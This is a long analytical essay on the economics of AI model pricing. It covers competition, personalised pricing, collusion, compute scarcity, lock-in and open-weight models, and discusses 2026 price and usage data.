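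Salesforce still records more than 95% of its revenue evenly over the life of each contract, according to S&P Global (2026). Benioff says that the company is trapped by old per-user prices and that "much more aggressive pricing" is possible. For now, an easier way to charge more is to move users to the premium editions of its sales and service software, which cost 60% to 80% more and which customers will need for its newest AI features. Only 5% of the employees who use the software have moved to them.

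Benioff also says that customers are asking to pay by outcome, but Constellation Research writes in *OpenAI’s 2026 focus on practical AI points to enterprise* that the idea appeals mainly to sellers. A buyer can test an offer by asking for two quotes on the same work, one per result and one per token, and running both for a month. If paying per result costs three times as much as paying per token, the buyer can decide whether avoiding the risk of paying for failed work is worth the difference.

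## Which market structures would let providers keep most of the gains

Even a provider that knows exactly what a task is worth can't charge that much if the customer has somewhere else to go. The most it can charge is

(value of its own work − value of the next-best option) + price of the next-best option

The user's next-best option may be a rival model, an employee or a consultant. If it is leaving the task undone, which has no value or cost, the provider can charge the task's full value.

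A customer who pays this maximum gains exactly as much as they would have from the next-best option, so how much users keep depends on the second-best supplier. If the leader improves its fault diagnosis so that it is worth $800 to the factory instead of $500, and no other supplier improves, the leader's maximum price also rises by $300, and paying it leaves the factory no better off.

### A rival in the market of 111 tasks

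Suppose a rival charges $2 for any task. Its memos and contract reviews are as good as the leader's, but its fault diagnosis is slower and worth only $300 to the factory, compared with $500 for the leader's. The leader can charge $2 for each memo or review, and $500 − $300 + $2 = $202 for the diagnosis. The table compares this rival with others, assuming that the leader can price each task separately and wins the customer when the two offers are equally good.

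| Rival | Leader's price for the diagnosis | Leader earns | Users keep | Capture share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does everything equally well | $2 | $111 | $1,178 | 9% |
| Does the diagnosis at a value of $300 | $202 | $311 | $978 | 24% |
| Can't do the diagnosis | $500 | $609 | $680 | 47% |
| No rival | $500 | $1,289 | $0 | 100% |

Of the $311 in the second row, $200 comes from the leader's better diagnosis. The leader earns the other $111 only because the rival charges more than its own cost. If the rival charged $1, the leader would earn just the $200 that its better model adds, and users would keep the $1,089 they could have gotten from the rival.

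Competition can also make the hardest tasks more expensive. With no rivals and a single price for every task, the leader charged $60. If a rival offers memos and reviews for $2 but can't do the diagnosis, the leader's best single price rises to $500. Users as a whole then keep $680 instead of $440, but the factory pays $440 more. TSE describes a similar split, in which low-value users switch to a cheap open-source model while high-value users stay with the premium one.

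### Monopoly and temporary leads

No provider has a monopoly on AI in general. Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, calculates that OpenAI's market share fell from 65% to 34% in three years. Over the same period, the Herfindahl–Hirschman index fell from 4,558 to 2,086. This index adds up the squares of all firms' percentage shares and reaches 10,000 for a monopoly. Du calls the 2,086 level moderately concentrated, but the 2023 US merger guidelines classify markets above 1,800 as highly concentrated.

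Market-wide shares are also a poor guide to pricing power over a particular task. The leader in the example could lose every memo and review to its rival and still charge $500 for the diagnosis. Investigators should therefore count the models that can do each task well enough, starting with the most valuable tasks.

A provider often doesn't stay the only one that can do something for long. Suppose the leader is alone in diagnosing faults for four months, faces the $300 rival for another four, and faces an equally capable rival at $2 for the last four. Over the year it earns $4,124 out of an available $15,468, or 27%. To stay at 47%, it would need to release a model every few months with a new, equally valuable capability that no rival had.

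Past prices fit this pattern fairly well. OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model, cost $15 per million input tokens in late 2024. In early 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek offered a comparable model, R1, for 55 cents. By the following quarter, newer reasoning models sold for around $10. Du concludes from R1's price that the premium on reasoning came from market power, not cost. This is probably partly right, but R1 may also have been cheaper to run than o1.

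Du also finds that prices of flagship models show almost no steady decline, while prices of the cheapest models halve about every 1.1 years. The flagship result is less informative than it looks because Du defines a flagship as a model that costs more than $5 per million tokens, so a model drops out of the category if its price falls to $5 or less.

*The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) finds frequent turnover among the leading models and their makers, using data from Microsoft's cloud and from OpenRouter, a marketplace for models. In June 2026, Axios put Anthropic ahead in *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch*, but warned that the lead "could be fleeting", partly because Google planned to raise $80 billion for its own AI build-out.

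A provider's lead would last longer if it helped the provider build its next model. According to Mowshowitz, this is Anthropic's core business plan, and the company says in its prospectus that it is using AI to improve AI and will lose to its rivals if it can't do this. If one provider succeeds well before the others, the short leads of the past will be a poor guide to how long its lead will last.

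### Close rivals and personalised prices

When two providers are equally good, each can win the other's customers by charging slightly less, until the price approaches cost. *Learning the Cost of Reliable Inference* (2026) proposes a platform where providers would compete for every query while the platform learns which of them can meet a guaranteed quality level at the lowest cost. The winner's average profit approaches the gap between its own cost and the next-cheapest qualified provider's. If the winner can review a contract for $1.00 and the next provider for $1.20, the winner earns 20 cents, even though the review is worth $60 to the customer.

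*On the Strategic Choice of Spatial Price Policy* (Thisse and Vives, 1988) shows that competing firms can do worse when they are able to set a different price for each customer. In its model, two firms sit at opposite ends of a line, and a customer's position on the line represents how strongly they prefer one firm to the other.

Suppose 100 users' preferences between two AI providers are spread evenly, from those who would pay $10 more for provider A to those who would pay $10 more for provider B. If each provider charges everyone the same price, both charge $10 above cost. If they can see each user's preference and set individual prices, provider B will cut its price to cost to win a user who prefers provider A by $6, so A can charge that user only $6 above cost. Nobody pays more than under a single price, and the average margin falls from $10 to $5.

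The table shows monthly profits. In the mixed cases, the provider with a single price sets it first.

| | B charges one price | B personalises |
|---|---|---|
| A charges one price | A $500, B $500 | A $125, B $563 |
| A personalises | A $563, B $125 | A $250, B $250 |

A and B each earn more by personalising, whatever the other does, so both personalise and earn $250 each. If neither had personalised, each would have earned $500.

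This outcome depends on the order in which the firms move. In a later paper, *On the strategic choice of spatial price policy*, the firm that personalises its prices moves first. Both firms may then keep single prices, or only one may personalise, depending on how much customers are willing to pay.

*Personalized Pricing and Competition* (Rhodes and Zhou, 2024) gives a more general answer. If nearly all potential customers already buy when each seller charges everyone the same price, personalised prices usually reduce total profits and help customers overall, although those with a strong preference for one product pay more. If many don't buy, the result can reverse. Personalised prices then bring in new customers, and the sellers may take most of what those customers gain. Some customers also value only one product at more than it costs to supply, so its seller is effectively a monopolist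 for them.

The reversal can happen even when few customers are priced out. In simulations with two firms, personalised pricing raised profits once charging everyone the same price kept about 11% to 18% of customers out of the market, depending on how their valuations were distributed. It hurt customers overall once that share reached 18% to 29%. More competitors helped customers, but in one simulation they still lost out with up to six firms, and in another only with one or two.

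The lobby group CCIA cites both papers in a debate about grocery prices, and it can reasonably argue that nearly everyone buys groceries. AI is different because price still rules out many possible uses, and the hardest tasks may have only one capable supplier. Personalised prices would probably reduce providers' profits on memos and increase them on fault diagnoses.

Rhodes and Zhou also find that customers can be worst off when only some firms have the data to personalise prices. This could easily happen in AI, since a provider that has handled a company's requests for two years knows far more about that company than a new competitor does.

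### Differentiated rivals

Providers can keep more of the gains if each is best at something different. Demirer and colleagues find that no model dominates across all uses. In *Demand for LLMs*, Fradkin (2025) reports that some new models mainly take users from competitors while others mainly attract new users, and sees this as evidence that providers can keep some pricing power.

*Pricing and Competition for Generative AI* (Mahmood, 2024) models how two providers would divide the tasks between them. Users retry until they get a good answer, so they compare providers on the price per attempt divided by the chance of success. Suppose model A costs $4 per attempt and succeeds at a coding task half the time, for an average of $8 per success. Model B succeeds 80% of the time, so it can charge up to $6.40 per attempt without exceeding that average.

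If B is much worse at another task, it will charge $6.40 and leave that task to A. If B is equally good at the other task and demand for the two tasks is equal, it earns more by charging $4 and winning both. A can't prevent this by cutting its price, because B will cut its price too. Mahmood proves that if the tasks are similar enough, a provider that launches first can end up with no revenue, whatever price it sets. But the first provider in this model can't respond once the second has set its price, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic can change their prices at any time.

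The model also assumes that users pick the best provider for each task. Demirer and colleagues find that more firms are using several models, but most still concentrate their use on one. Their preliminary estimate of the short-run price elasticity is just above one, so a 1% price increase reduces use by slightly more than 1%. If customers respond that weakly to a single provider's price, the provider has a lot of pricing power. A profit-maximising firm sets its margin at one divided by the elasticity, so an elasticity of 1.1 would imply a margin of 91%. But customers have time to switch over a year or two, so a provider that set prices based on their short-run behaviour could lose many of them.

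### Collusion

Two equally good providers could together earn as much as a monopolist if neither undercut the other. At a single price of $60, they would share $649 a month. If one secretly charged slightly less, it could take nearly all of the $649 until the other found out and started a price war that left both with nothing.

When two providers collude, undercutting the agreed price is more likely to be profitable if the other provider would be slow to notice or the agreement would soon end anyway. If there is a 10% chance each month that a new model ends the agreement, undercutting becomes profitable once detection takes about seven months. A cut in a public token price is visible the same day, but a discount in a private annual contract could easily stay hidden that long. Collusion would therefore be easier to sustain on list prices than on large contracts.

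The matching token prices of Anthropic's and OpenAI's top models are weak evidence of price coordination, because close competitors would also end up with the same prices. The November price cuts point more toward competition, as does Parekh's account of OpenAI cutting prices to catch up with Anthropic among large business customers. Prices that stayed level for a long time while costs fell and chips sat idle would be stronger evidence of coordination.

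AI can also set prices for other businesses. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) investigates collusion between pricing agents built on four providers' models, each managing one of four simulated firms. This differs from how AI companies price their own models, though they could also use software to set those prices.

### Scarce computing capacity

Providers can keep prices high without colluding when their chips are all busy, because a provider that undercuts its rivals can't serve the customers it would win. Suppose two identical providers can together handle only 10 tasks a month. Customers have eleven tasks worth at least $60 each, so they bid the price up to $60. The providers earn $590, or 46% of the available surplus. If they could handle all 111 tasks, competition would push the price down towards $1.

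Capacity was tight in late 2026. Patience, an industry analyst, cites a November survey by the research firm Futurum in which 62% of companies using Claude said that usage limits had slowed or blocked their work in the previous 30 days. The figures for ChatGPT and Google's Gemini were 37% and 32%. Some of these companies had used up their plan's allowance, so a shortage of chips doesn't explain all of these interruptions.

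High margins are harder to interpret when chips are scarce. According to Kahn, Anthropic took in $16.28 billion in the first half of 2026 and spent $2.4 billion serving customers' tokens, which gives the same 85% margin discussed earlier. Such a margin would be hard to sustain in a market with close rivals and spare chips. But when all the chips are in use, serving one more customer means turning another away, so the true cost of a task includes what that other customer would have paid.

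Chip owners may take much of this gain. In the example, they could raise the rent by up to $59 per task before the providers stopped making money. Anthropic has already paid heavily for capacity at short notice, and it rents some from a competitor, SpaceX's xAI division. According to PitchBook (2026), either side can end that contract with 90 days' notice, and an emergency move would cost Anthropic an estimated $3 billion to $5 billion. Patience argues that the cloud companies, which own most of Anthropic's capacity, gain influence over its costs and therefore over the prices its customers pay.

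A shortage may also turn into a glut. Anthropic has committed to at least $475 billion of future cloud computing, and it must pay for much of that even if it goes unused. If demand falls short, serving another task will cost Anthropic almost nothing, so it will have a strong incentive to cut prices to use the spare capacity.

### Power over existing customers

Strong competition for new customers doesn't always keep prices low for existing ones, because switching providers costs them money. Suppose a firm buys ten contract reviews a month, and two equally good providers charge $2 per review. Moving its templates, past reviews and staff to the other provider would cost $600. If the firm would stay with the new provider for two years, its current provider can charge up to $25 a month extra, which raises the price to $4.50 per review.

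If the firm expects to move again in six months when a better model comes out, it has less time to recover the cost of moving, so the current provider can charge $12. Fast progress can therefore make customers with complicated systems easier to exploit, although it also gives them a reason to build systems that work with any model.

Stored context has a similar effect. After a year of use, a model may have access to a company's past contracts, its preferred wording and corrections from its lawyers. A rival without this context does worse work at first, even if its model is just as good. The customer can reduce the gap by storing the records itself in a form other models can read.

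Lock-in doesn't necessarily raise the provider's total share. If providers know that a customer will later be worth an extra $600, they may offer up to $600 in discounts to win them. Users lose when they don't expect the later price increase, or when few providers compete for them at the start. An investigator should add up what a customer pays over the whole relationship, including the introductory period.

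Anthropic's customers aren't yet tightly bound by contract. According to Kahn, about 80% of the company's revenue in the first half came from businesses that pay for what they use. In June, customers had committed to about $10.8 billion of future purchases, less than Anthropic's revenue for the second quarter. But Anthropic is increasingly moving large customers to multi-year spending commitments that they can't cancel.

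Investors would like more lock-in. In Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky*, analyst Harrison Rolfes says Anthropic needs to become so deeply integrated into its customers' businesses that switching would be almost impossible. Cloud computing offers better evidence on how much sellers gain from lock-in, because its customers have faced similar obstacles to switching for longer.

Control over distribution can also weaken a customer's alternatives. Athey and Scott Morton (2025) warn in *Artificial Intelligence, Competition, and Welfare* that companies with market power already control many phone operating systems, office programs and online platforms, and that some of these companies also supply AI. Suppose a rival's contract review is worth $60 to a customer, but only $45 if someone has to copy every document out of the office software by hand. The assistant built into that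 software can then charge $17 instead of $2.

Bans on resale protect price differences between customers, who can have a strong incentive to resell access. In June, *AI costs spike as subscriptions hit pricing wall* (Morales, 2026) reported that the usage included in a $200 ChatGPT subscription could cost as much as $14,000 at per-token developer prices. Anyone who could run a business on such subscriptions would have little reason to pay those prices.

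Anthropic closed one such route in April. *The Horrible Economics of AI Are Starting to Come Crashing Down* (Tangermann 2026) reports that it stopped subscribers from using their flat-rate plans through OpenClaw, an agent tool made by another developer, and had them pay by the token instead. Anthropic said that its subscriptions weren't designed for such heavy use and that it was prioritizing customers of its own products and developer service. That reason is plausible when chips are short, but the rule also keeps heavy users from avoiding the higher price, and it would still do so if chips became plentiful.

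### Large buyers and providers that become competitors

A large buyer can often bargain for less than the maximum price. In the example with the $300 rival, the factory would pay up to $202 for the diagnosis and the leader would accept anything over $1. If they split the difference, the price is $101.50, and the leader earns half as much as it would at $202.

How the gains are split depends on what each side loses if price negotiations fail. A provider with other customers waiting can sell the capacity to one of them, but a provider with idle chips loses the whole sale. Buyers have more leverage if they already use a second supplier. The managers who described Anthropic's discount rules in Parekh's summary worked at three software firms that buy from both Anthropic and OpenAI, so those firms could shift their spending fairly easily.

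The buyer may not keep the gain either. A law firm that saves $58 on each review will have to pass most of the saving on to clients if every other law firm saves the same amount. In the theoretical model of *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (2026), a provider always earns more when its business customers compete harder on quality. Harder competition on price reduces the provider's earnings if competition on quality is already strong, and increases them if it isn't.

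A provider could also keep its best model to itself and enter its customers' market, as some companies that began by selling AI to drug makers have done. For example, it could repair machines itself instead of selling fault diagnosis to repair companies.

But it would still face the same limit on price. If a repair company can use the rival model to offer the factory a diagnosis worth $300 for $2, the provider can charge the factory only $202 for its own diagnosis worth $500. The provider would also have to pay for mechanics, insurance and sales staff, and other customers might stop trusting it with their data. Entry makes most sense when the provider is far ahead and customers won't agree to a price that reflects this. AI research is the easiest market for a provider to enter because it already has the staff and the chips.

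### What a monopolist would do to a whole economy

The examples so far have taken users' alternatives as fixed. Athey and Scott Morton model what happens when AI also changes wages and the number of firms. They assume that a foreign monopolist supplies AI to one sector of a country's economy, where many firms sell slightly different products and new firms can enter freely. Firms that adopt AI no longer need their less-skilled workers, who have to find jobs in the rest of the economy, which pushes down wages there.

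The monopolist can charge each firm a usage fee for every unit it produces, which resembles a token price, and an access fee, which resembles a fixed subscription. A higher usage fee raises firms' costs and therefore their prices. With a higher access fee, fewer firms can cover their fixed costs, so consumers have fewer products to choose from.

Firms adopt AI only if it is at least as profitable as the old way of working. The highest usage fee they will accept is

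old unit cost × (*F* ÷ (*F* + access fee))^(1/(σ−1)) − skilled wages per unit

where *F* is a firm's other fixed cost and σ measures how easily consumers switch between products. Athey and Scott Morton call this limit the adoption frontier. The table applies the formula to a sector where the old unit cost is $10, skilled wages are $4 per unit, *F* is $100 and σ is 5. It holds wages and national income constant.

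| Access fee | Highest usage fee | Unit cost with AI | Firms, if 100 without an access fee |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $6.00 | $10.00 | 100 |
| $50 | $5.04 | $9.04 | 67 |
| $100 | $4.41 | $8.41 | 50 |

In the first row, AI replaces $6 of labour per unit and the monopolist charges $6 for it, so prices don't fall. In the last row, products are 16% cheaper but there are half as many firms. In this model, the lower prices and the reduction in firms cancel out exactly, and consumers are no better off in any of the three rows.

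The monopolist usually does best somewhere on the frontier, unless higher fees would shrink the country's income too much. Capping only one fee may therefore achieve little. If a regulator limits the usage fee to $5.04, the monopolist can add a $50 access fee. If the regulator bans access fees, the monopolist can raise the usage fee back to $6.

The frontier moves as AI spreads. Displaced workers accept lower wages, which makes the old way of working cheaper and limits what the monopolist can charge. The next-best-option rule applies here too, with human labour as the alternative. But a slightly higher AI price doesn't bring the old jobs back, because firms in the model either adopt AI completely or not at all. Displaced workers can then lose from lower wages and later from higher prices.

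The model's most pessimistic results depend on the assumption that all AI profits leave the country. This is roughly true for a country that imports its AI, but much less so for the United States, where some of the money returns as wages, taxes and dividends. Athey and Scott Morton argue that the assumption can also be a useful approximation where a country's own AI companies don't share their profits widely. The model also assumes a single supplier that charges every firm the same fees. It is a good guide to how a monopolist might behave, but not a forecast for a market with several providers.

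### What to look for

Several of these structures can exist at once. In late 2026, matching price lists and recent price cuts suggest that providers compete closely for routine work, while usage limits suggest that capacity is scarce. The shares in the table are for the market of 111 tasks. The collusion figure is based on one price for everything, while the monopoly figure is based on a separate price for each task.

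| Structure | Share providers could keep | Observable conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Monopoly | Up to 100% | Only one model passes the buyer's own tests for the task, and human labour is a poor substitute |
| Temporary lead | 47%, then falling | The price premium shrinks within months of a rival's release |
| Close rivals | 0% to 9% | Several models pass the same tests, customers move between them, and prices follow costs down |
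| Differentiated rivals | 24% in the main example | Different models win different tasks, and each provider charges more where it is strongest |
| Collusion | Up to 50% | Prices stay level while costs fall and chips stand idle, and providers don't try to win each other's large customers |
| Scarce capacity | 46% | Providers limit use and turn work away, and prices fall when new data centres open |
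| Lock-in | Rises with the switching cost | Long-standing customers pay more than new ones for the same service, and few leave after a price increase |
| Entry into customers' markets | Limited by rivals' models | The provider's own products get the best model or more capacity before outside customers do |

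## How far open-weight models limit prices

When a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers set during training, any firm with enough chips can download them and sell access to the model. If one host charges $5 for a contract review that costs $1 to run, another can sell the same review for $4. Competition pushes the price down until it roughly covers computing, staff and a normal profit. Hosts don't pay for training, so the price doesn't have to recover that cost. A closed provider, which keeps its weights private, can charge more than that price only to the extent that its work is worth more.

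The developer of an open-weight model can't take back copies that other firms have already downloaded, and when many firms host the model, none of them can raise the market price alone. An ordinary rival, by contrast, can raise its price next year or stop selling to a customer.

In late 2025, Demirer and colleagues counted 14 open-weight models with ten or more hosts on the model marketplace OpenRouter, while most closed models had only one seller. *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* (Nagle and Yue, 2025) gives the example of DeepSeek-V3, which had 16 hosts, while only OpenAI and Microsoft sold GPT-5. But 137 other open models had a single host. Hosts of the same model charged very different prices, and faster hosts tended to charge more, so a buyer has to shop around to get a price close to cost.

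### How a leader responds to an open-weight rival

In the 2026 version of Bergemann, Bonatti and Smolin's menu-pricing model, low-value users leave for an open-source rival, high-value users stay with the leader, and prices fall most for the users in between.

To illustrate this, we can add a third kind of user to the earlier market for monthly plans. There is one user of each kind, and they value a unit of quality at $6, $8 and $10. As before, supplying *q* units costs *q*²/2 dollars. Hosts sell an open model at cost, but it offers at most 2 units of quality, or 4 in a better version.

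| | No open model | Open model with up to 2 units | Open model with up to 4 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-value user buys | 2 units for $12 | 2 units for $2, from a host | 4 units for $8, from a host |
| Middle user buys | 6 units for $44 | 6 units for $34 | 6 units for $24 |
| High-value user buys | 10 units for $84 | 10 units for $74 | 10 units for $64 |
| Leader earns | $70 | $40 | $20 |
| Users keep | $20 | $50 | $76 |
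| Lost | $10 | $10 | $4 |
| Leader's capture share | 70% | 40% | 20% |

The 2-unit open model gives the low-value user $12 of quality for $2, so this user leaves the leader. The leader could win this user back by enlarging its small plan, but its other customers would find that plan attractive too, and the leader would lose more on them than it gained from the returning user.

The middle user would gain $14 from the open model and only $4 from the leader's $44 plan, so the leader has to cut that price to $34. The lower price would attract the high-value user to the middle plan, so the leader also has to take $10 off the large plan. These cuts lower the middle plan's price by 23% and the large plan's by 12%.

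The high-value user saves $10 without using the open model. A low market share for open models therefore doesn't prove that they have little effect on prices.

### What buyers chose in 2025

Open models were much cheaper in 2025, but most buyers on OpenRouter still used closed ones. Demirer and colleagues found that open models cost about 90% less than closed models with the same benchmark score. They write that the open share of tokens stayed below 30%, although in their own weekly data it rose from 25% in January to 45% in August. The share fell back to 25% by December, after xAI released a popular closed model for coding.

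Nagle and Yue studied OpenRouter from May to September 2025. Closed models cost six times as much as open ones on average, yet they accounted for about 80% of tokens and about 96% of revenue. The open models that people used scored about 90% as high as the closed ones on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science questions. Open models took an average of 27 weeks to match the best closed model on that test in early 2024, and 13 weeks a year later.

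Nagle and Yue then looked for cases where users picked a closed model that scored lower and cost more than an available open one. Switching all of this use to the better open model would have saved between 57% and 80% of what people spent on OpenRouter. They applied a rate of about 70% to an estimated $35.1 billion market to get their main estimate, that users missed out on $24.8 billion of savings in 2025. They estimate that people who already used open models saved between $350 million and $1.23 billion.

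The $24.8 billion estimate is rough because OpenRouter handled less than 1% of the market and its users may not have been typical. It also counts the whole price difference as waste whenever the open model did better on the benchmarks. Some of those buyers were probably paying for reliability, data protection or customer support, which benchmarks don't measure. If everyone had switched at once, hosts would have needed far more chips, so the open models wouldn't have stayed as cheap.

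### Open-weight use in 2026

Open models' share of use grew very quickly in 2026, but their share of spending grew much less. Three companies that route requests to many models publish data on this. OpenRouter's *State of AI 2026* (2026) covers mostly developers. Vercel, which hosts web applications, published its figures for June in *Open-weight models surge to 29% of volume, price per token flattens* (2026) and for July in *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls 13.6%* (2026). Vaughan-Nichols (2026) reports Vercel's August figures in *Open-Weight AI Models Seize Token Lead*.

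The third company, Databricks, sells data software. It uses anonymised traffic from thousands of enterprises, which Blake (2026) summarises in *Open-Weight AI Model Use Quadrupled in Enterprises*. Menlo Ventures' *2026* (2026) also covers enterprises, using a survey of 400 American decision-makers. Menlo is a venture capital firm that has invested in Anthropic and OpenRouter.

| Data | Period | Open share of tokens | Open share of spending |
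|---|---|---|---|
| OpenRouter | Early December 2025 | 31% | – |
| OpenRouter | Late November 2026 | 78% | Just over 25% |
| Vercel | June 2026 | 29% | Under 4% |
| Vercel | July 2026 | 36% | 8.6% |
| Vaughan-Nichols, Vercel data | August 2026 | 56% | 14% |
| Blake, Databricks data | July 2026 | 7.3% | – |
| Blake, Databricks data | November 2026 | 30.9% | – |
| Menlo Ventures | September 2026 | 19% | 4% |

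A widely circulated mid-2026 snapshot of OpenRouter put open models' share of tokens at 69%. The venture capitalist Tunguz, who published it, counted only tokens he could assign to a named open or closed model.

OpenRouter's figures are a poor guide to what large companies do. Its users chose a service whose main attraction is easy access to many models, so they are probably more willing than most to try a cheap one. The data also leave out companies that contract directly with Anthropic or OpenAI. Companies that run open models on their own hardware are missing too, which understates open models' share, but Nagle and Yue think that OpenRouter overstates it on balance.

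Tokens are also a misleading unit because AI agents use so many of them. An agent sends its earlier instructions and files back to the model at every step. In October, the average agent request on OpenRouter contained 86,200 tokens, while the average request from a person contained about 3,500. Agents accounted for 79% of tokens in November, so a few developers who move their agents to a cheap open model can shift the total a lot.

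Menlo's figures for open models' shares of tokens and spending are consistent with its price data. According to 观察者网's *美国企业开源模型账单，89%付给中国AI* (2026), Menlo puts the average price of a million tokens at about 13 cents for open models and 70 cents for closed ones. At those prices, open models' 19% of tokens would account for about 4% of spending. The average open-model price is 81% lower, but this compares all open use with all closed use, including much harder tasks.

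The price difference between open and closed models is smaller at the top of the market. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) found in September that the best open model scored three points below the closed leader on a widely used index and cost 60% as much. Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Z.ai's GLM 5.2 cost more than eleven times as much per token as DeepSeek's models, and they account for nearly all of the July growth in open models' share of spending on Vercel. A strong new open model may need a lot of hardware and have few hosts at first, so its price can start well above cost.

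### Prices through 2026

In spring and early summer, the best closed models became more expensive even as open models gained users. The average price per token on Vercel rose almost 20% in May. It stayed flat in June because closed frontier models became about 12% more expensive, which offset the growing use of cheap open models. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June at $50 per million output tokens, twice the price of Opus 5 according to Tunguz. He also reports that the output price of Google's flagship rose from $1.50 to $12 over four generations.

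On 30 July, OpenAI cut the prices of its two cheaper GPT-5.6 models. The table shows the prices per million output tokens. The earlier prices come from a changelog by LLM Gateway.

| Model | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna, the cheapest | $6.00 | $1.20 | −80% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra, mid-range | $15.00 | $12.00 | −20% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, the most powerful | $30.00 | $30.00 | None |

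OpenAI's *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* (2026) attributes the cuts to efficiency gains. It says Sol helped lower the cost of serving the model by 20% and raise token-generation efficiency by more than 15%. Together, those gains would justify a cut of around 30%, though OpenAI also mentions years of other improvements. Efficiency alone doesn't easily explain why Luna became 80% cheaper while Sol's price didn't change. Competition may explain this better, since cheap open models could do much of Luna's work but less of Sol's. Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) mentions pressure from Chinese open-weight models on both OpenAI and Anthropic.

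OpenAI's price cuts only partly match the theory, in which the leader gives up its low-value users and cuts the price of its middle plan by the largest percentage. OpenAI instead cut the price of its cheapest model most, presumably because it wanted to keep low-value users and thought some would later buy more expensive models.

Buyers were also moving to cheaper models. Vercel's average price per token fell 13.6% in July, but it would have been about flat if customers had kept June's mix of models. Kitson (2026), in *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time*, reports a further 23.2% fall in August. On OpenRouter, the average price fell 84% between early January and late November, while paid use grew 52-fold and spending grew 8.4-fold. An average like this can fall sharply even if no provider changes its prices.

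In 2026 the price of routine work fell steeply, but the price of a token from OpenAI's best model rose. Even after Anthropic and OpenAI cut their top models' prices in November, output from GPT-6.2 Astra costs a third more than output from GPT-5.6 Sol did in July. Astra is a better model, so customers may well be getting more for their money.

Open models probably contributed to the November cuts, since their share of spending on Vercel had more than tripled between June and August. But Anthropic and OpenAI were also competing closely with each other, and the price data can't separate the two effects.

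### The GPT-5.6 discounts

OpenRouter sold Luna and Terra at half price from 27 July to 14 August. Together with OpenAI's own cuts, this discount cut Luna's price by 90% and Terra's by 60% for most of the period. OpenRouter's *GPT 5.6 Discounts & Jevons Paradox* reports that average daily use of Luna rose 13.8 times and use of Terra 5.6 times. Use of Sol, which launched on the same day as the other two and stayed at full price, rose by only 11%.

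These increases look enormous beside the elasticity of about 1.1 that Demirer and colleagues estimated, but the price cuts were enormous too. For large changes, economists calculate the elasticity with logarithms:

elasticity = ln(use after ÷ use before) ÷ ln(price before ÷ price after)

For Luna, this gives ln(13.8) ÷ ln(10), or about 1.1. For Terra, it gives ln(5.6) ÷ ln(2.5), or about 1.9. Customers used nearly 14 times as much Luna at a tenth of the price, so their spending on it rose by only about 38%. Spending on Terra slightly more than doubled.

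The match between Luna's elasticity and the earlier estimate is partly a coincidence, because the two measure different things. Demirer and colleagues used daily price differences between hosts of the same open-weight model, so their estimate doesn't show how readily customers leave a closed model. The 91% margin such an elasticity would imply therefore can't be applied to Anthropic or OpenAI. Their estimate is also surprisingly low for hosts that sell an identical model, which suggests that many customers don't shop around even when hosts differ only in speed and price.

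EconoTimes' *OpenRouter Paid Token Use Rose 44-Fold as Average Prices Fell* (2026) gives another OpenRouter measure, which compares changes in use with changes in the average price. This measure fell from 5.5 in the second quarter to 1.6 in the third and 1.2 in the fourth. The second-quarter figure almost certainly overstates the effect of prices, because agents were improving quickly and use would have grown a lot anyway.

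OpenAI's discounts of up to 90% on Luna and Terra drew some usage from other companies, but not much. In three weeks, the two models' combined share of OpenRouter's tokens rose from 0.7% to 7.8%. OpenAI's other models lost 1.9 percentage points and its competitors lost 5.3, so about three-quarters of the gain came from outside OpenAI. But the competitors had started with about 93% of all tokens, so they lost less than 6% of their share.

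OpenRouter grouped all competitors together, so its figures don't show how many of the new users came from open models. The 2025 evidence also suggests that substitution between developers is limited. Demirer and colleagues found that when Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, use of Claude 3.5 fell by nearly as much as use of the new model rose, while use of other companies' models fell little.

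After the discounts ended, OpenRouter's customers paid twice as much for Luna and Terra, but average daily use rose to 1.38 times its level during the discount period. Only about a third of the customers who had tried the models kept using them, so those who stayed must have been much heavier users than average. These figures cover just six days, but they suggest that some large customers would have moved earlier if they had tested the models.

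### Better models or slow buyers

Closed models may cost more than open-weight ones because they do better work, or because buyers are slow to switch. A premium for better work lasts only as long as the technical lead does. If buyers are just slow to switch, they are paying for something they could get elsewhere for less, and the provider's share should fall as they find out.

For important work, Tunguz (2025) favoured the first explanation. He wrote that closed providers keep their pricing power on such work, while open models take the work of users who care most about cost.

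Vercel's customers can switch models by changing one line of code, and they often do. Among teams with substantial use in both June and July, three in four changed at least a tenth of their model mix. Yet Anthropic received 65% of spending in July, and its tokens cost 4.4 times as much, on average, as other providers' tokens. Among coding agents, its share of spending was more than 80%. Slow switching can't explain much of the price premium. The premium may be smaller for customers with discounts, because Vercel values all use at list prices.

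Even a small difference in quality can justify a large difference in price, because AI costs much less than the people who check its work. Suppose a contract review costs $5 from a closed model and 50 cents from an open one. If the lawyer's time costs $120 an hour, the $4.50 saving disappears when the open model's review takes an extra two and a quarter minutes to check. Benchmarks might not detect a difference that small.

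This also explains why valuable work doesn't always go to expensive models. In late 2025, legal requests on OpenRouter went to models that cost an average of $0.16 per million input tokens, compared with $1.40 for requests about search-engine optimisation. Legal mistakes can be very expensive, but users pay extra for a model only if it makes fewer of them.

The timing of switches also suggests that customers switch because open models have improved. Tunguz finds that use jumps when developers release new open models. Daily use of GLM 5.2 on Vercel grew about 50-fold in its first two weeks. If customers were simply slow to switch, open models' share should rise gradually after they catch up. OpenRouter says much of the 2026 shift happened because open models became good enough to run agents.

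Large companies seem slower to adopt open models. In July, open models had 36% of tokens on Vercel but only 7.3% among Databricks' enterprise customers, although both groups could choose from mostly the same models. By November, the Databricks figure had quadrupled. Some of the difference arose because the two groups use models for different work, but security reviews and purchasing rules probably delayed many companies. Many also lack the skills to get the most out of open models. According to 观察者网, Menlo found that only 10% of AI developers train models further, and 91% of those rely on outside partners.

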